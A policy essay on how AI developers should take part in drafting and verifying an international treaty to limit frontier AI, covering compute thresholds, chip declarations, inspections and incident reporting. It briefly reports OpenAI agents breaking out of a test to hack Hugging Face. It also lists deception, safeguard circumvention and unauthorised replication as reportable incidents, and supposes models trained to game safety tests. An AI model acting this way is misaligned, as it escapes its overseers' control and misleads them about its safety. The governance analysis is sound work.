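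Researchers have drafted agreements without waiting for governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under this draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which a network of government testing institutes would audit powerful models and could pause their development.

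### Definitions and thresholds

Most proposals decide which models to regulate based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but it is fairly easy to measure because it depends on expensive chips that few companies make. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²².

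Developers have trained many models of different sizes, so they have the best idea of what a given amount of compute can produce. But a developer would gain from a compute limit just above what its own next model needs, or from a way of counting compute that favours it. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether to count only a model's initial training or also its later training and the compute it uses to answer questions. A company that relied heavily on later training would prefer not to count it.

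Government institutes can test finished models, and academics can train small ones and extrapolate to larger ones, but neither can afford a series of frontier training runs. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, notes that Britain gave its testing institute £100 million for its first two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, because better methods let companies reach the same capability with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Their data stop in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

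DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a limit of 10²⁴ would have ruled it out. But if the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every eight months, it falls to a quarter in 16 months, and a company could then train one without breaking the treaty. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to cut it to an eighth of its original level over two years.

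| Compute needed halves every | Equal of DeepSeek-R1 becomes legal after | Equally strict limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 28 months | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 8 months | 16 months | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5 months | 10 months | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP |

The last row assumes that efficiency now improves twice as fast as in the central estimate. A developer that wanted a lenient limit would have a reason to make its progress look slow. If it persuaded negotiators that the halving time was 14 months when it was 5, the limit after two years would be more than eight times as high as it should be.

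Outsiders find such a claim hard to check. To measure the rate, they need to know the performance and training compute of many models, and companies publish performance much more often than compute. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a company trains a model with an old method and a new one and compares the costs, but the company has little reason to share the results. It may also not have released its best models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump, but that its internal models rule this out.

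Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. A government institute could run the tests, but it would still have to get the compute figures from the developer.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, recently had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

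METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence, an index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Faster progress in capability makes an estimate based on data up to 2023 look risky to use in a treaty, although compute needs may not be falling at exactly the same pace, since a company may also be using more compute.

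Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers cannot properly judge METR's conclusion. The assessment states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

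Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. This concern is plausible, and the parties to a treaty meant to slow AI development would also have an interest in keeping such information from spreading. But negotiators would need it to set a compute threshold and keep it up to date.

An earlier episode shows how a company can mislead without saying anything false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated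 a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that METR will criticise a company that gave it access. But an outside reviewer with less time depends more on what the company chooses to supply. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model before its release, it relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few tests over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

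Governments also have difficulty verifying assessments of AI developers. A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full METR assessment in November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A treaty could settle such disputes in advance by giving inspectors, rather than the company, the right to see the evidence and decide what must stay secret.

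### Declarations of chips and training runs

Developers know how many chips they use, where the chips are and what jobs they run. A company could best hide a training run by declaring it as inference, which is answering customers' requests, since both can use the same chips.

Chipmakers and cloud companies could check part of what AI developers declare. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, so their sales records should roughly match the declarations. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips and a duty on sellers to identify their customers. But these companies are poor judges of how strict the limits should be, because they profit when developers buy more. Google and Microsoft, which rent out computers, also build models themselves.

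Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach the monitored level of 10²². The rule is much better at preventing large secret runs than small ones.

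However, inspectors would learn little about how chips are used by counting them. At the same speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If their owner declared a single training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and said the rest was inference, the run would account for less than 2% of the total. A banned run would take the cluster about three days, and inspectors could miss it if their estimate of the inference work was off by little more than 3%, an error that the chemical treaty's designers considered tolerable. Chips do not leave a by-product like the chemical traces on a pipe, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing while they ran.

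### Inspections and how to rehearse them

Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would report what kind of work the chips were doing, which would reduce the need for visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues also favour controls built into chips but accept that many are not ready for use.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed another method in 2023, in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The company would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check that each snapshot led to the next. They would need a secure computer that both sides trusted, because the record would include the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

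Governments could rehearse these methods before agreeing on any text, as they did at chemical plants. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes steps towards the full agreement, which would leave time for trials. Government laboratories with large AI computers could host the first trials, and commercial data centres could follow once the procedure worked.

In each trial, the host would declare its chips and jobs, and an independent team would disguise a small training run as inference. The inspectors would have to find the run using only the access that the draft treaty allowed. A small training run is harmless, unlike making nerve gas to test inspectors at a chemical plant, and may take only hours, so the organisers could repeat the test many times. If inspectors found all of 29 hidden runs, negotiators could be fairly sure that the method worked, because a method that missed one run in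 ten would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

An engineer from a rival developer could join the inspectors with orders to learn as much as possible, as the engineer at Monsanto's herbicide plant did. Developers would help with both tests because they know the likely disguises and which details a competitor would want. But they might offer an unusually tidy site or exaggerate the disruption, so the organisers should choose the site and measure lost computing time themselves.

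Even perfect results would not reveal data centres that a government never declared. To find those, Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, records of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

### Model weights and research secrets

A model's weights pose the same problem as a drug company's valuable microbes, because anyone who takes a copy has the whole thing. Research secrets are harder to guard, because an inspector can remember a training method and describe it to someone else.

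Developers know which of their records would be worth stealing, but they would gain by calling almost everything secret, because each restriction that protected their methods would also limit what inspectors could learn about compliance. National security agencies can judge how well a company protects its model weights, and former employees can say whether a supposed secret is common knowledge in the industry.

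Managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, is a partial solution. Software at a data centre could report whether a job was training and how much compute it had used without revealing the weights, much as chemical tests at inspected plants can give only a yes-or-no result. Inspectors would have to be confident that the host had not altered the software, and the host would have to be confident that the software did not copy anything. A company that helped to design the software would know its weaknesses, so a rival and a government laboratory should examine it too.

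### Incident reports

Developers usually know first when a model escapes its limits, and they have logs of what it did. But they have reasons to report an incident late or call it minor, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Chatham House says that publishing a weakness can also be a security risk.

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee asks the British government what reporting rules covered such an event and whether they were adequate. Hugging Face was a separate company with its own records, but if a model had deceived only its developer's staff, the public might have learned of it only from the developer or a whistleblower.

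The duty to report should therefore depend on observable events rather than on the company's opinion of how serious they were. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists deceptive behaviour, the circumvention of safeguards and unauthorised replication among the incidents that companies might have to report. Developers could tell negotiators which of these their logs would reliably record. Cloud companies and victims could then report the same events separately, which would make omissions easier to notice.

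### Revising the limits

The compute example suggests that a threshold would need revising every few months. One proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues would have states meet at least once a year to revise it, and other researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Few diplomatic conferences can work that fast. The EU lets its Commission change the compute threshold in its AI law without full parliamentary approval, and a treaty could give a technical panel a similar power within set bounds.

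A treaty that restricted AI development would also need rules for relaxing the limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Finke warns that companies with a stake in the outcome would work hard to meet those conditions, whether or not doing so served the conditions' purpose. If the treaty required a good score on a safety test, for example, developers might train models to pass the test without making them safer. Other parties might try to keep the limits after they had stopped being useful.

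Developers could supply much of the safety research for such a decision, but others would have to judge it. Government institutes and academics could do this if they had access to the models, though Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Finke also considers a council of experts, which would need some members who do not expect to work for a developer. In a letter, the science committee's chair objected that Matt Clifford kept his post as chair of a British public research agency while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

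### How far the chemical analogy holds

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of their models. This comparison has some advantages over the more common one with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, records the objections to the nuclear comparison that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private companies develop much of it. Both are also true of industrial chemistry. But the AI and chemical industries differ in at least four ways that matter for the companies' role.

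The Chemical Weapons Convention covers thousands of plants, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Governments could easily identify these companies, and inspectors could visit them all often. But each company would have more influence, and fewer rivals could contradict its claims. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. The chemical weapons inspectorate can often hide which plant a figure came from, but if only five companies supplied data, an expert could probably guess which one had the largest cluster.

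The chemical weapons ban cost chemical companies no sales, but an AI treaty would regulate the developers' main product, so their position is closer to that of the plastics makers. Some developers say they want limits. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for example, called for a slowdown. The call may well be sincere, but a leading company could also benefit from a rule that stopped others from catching up.

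Chemistry also changes much more slowly than AI. A ton of thiodiglycol can make as much mustard gas today as it could in 1993, so negotiators could spend years on a threshold and expect it to last. An AI threshold that took as long to negotiate would be out of date before states signed it. Developers would therefore have a bigger role after signature than chemical companies had, because the parties would keep needing new data from them.

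The rivalry between the United States and China may be the most serious difference. The Soviet Union eventually accepted short-notice inspections of chemical sites, but Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. Chinese and American negotiators would also have little reason to trust figures from each other's companies. According to Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, partly because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A draft shaped by American developers could provoke the same suspicion even if it were technically sound.

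Hatz argues that an imperfect analogy can still show what will not work. The chemical case supports rehearsals, compulsory declarations and managed access. It gives much less reason to expect AI developers to be as helpful as chemical companies that had no weapons to sell.

### Three views of the developers' role

Developers themselves argue that they should be closely involved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on how its makers train, test and restrain it. If so, rules written without them could easily miss important precautions. The essay sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The main objection to developers' involvement is the risk of regulatory capture, and Amodei accepts part of it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules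 as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the essay warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

Others would take the companies' advice but keep them out of the drafting. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. The committee has also asked for evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety, which lets companies make their case without helping to draft it. The British government is also building its own expertise. According to *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament, Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release and will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

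However, governments may not know enough to use the advice well. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which the committee notes does not guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents. The committee therefore wants legal powers to obtain both. Officials could then ask for the logs and compute records behind a company's claim instead of relying on its summary.

The case for excluding developers is modeled on the tobacco treaty, and campaigners have made a similar case for excluding fossil fuel companies from the climate talks. It is most persuasive for an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would stop developers from doing what their investors pay them to do. Because the developers' interests would be so far from their own, negotiators would lose little by ignoring the companies' unproven claims. But they would still need the companies' records, which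 most governments have no power to demand. The committee points out that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.
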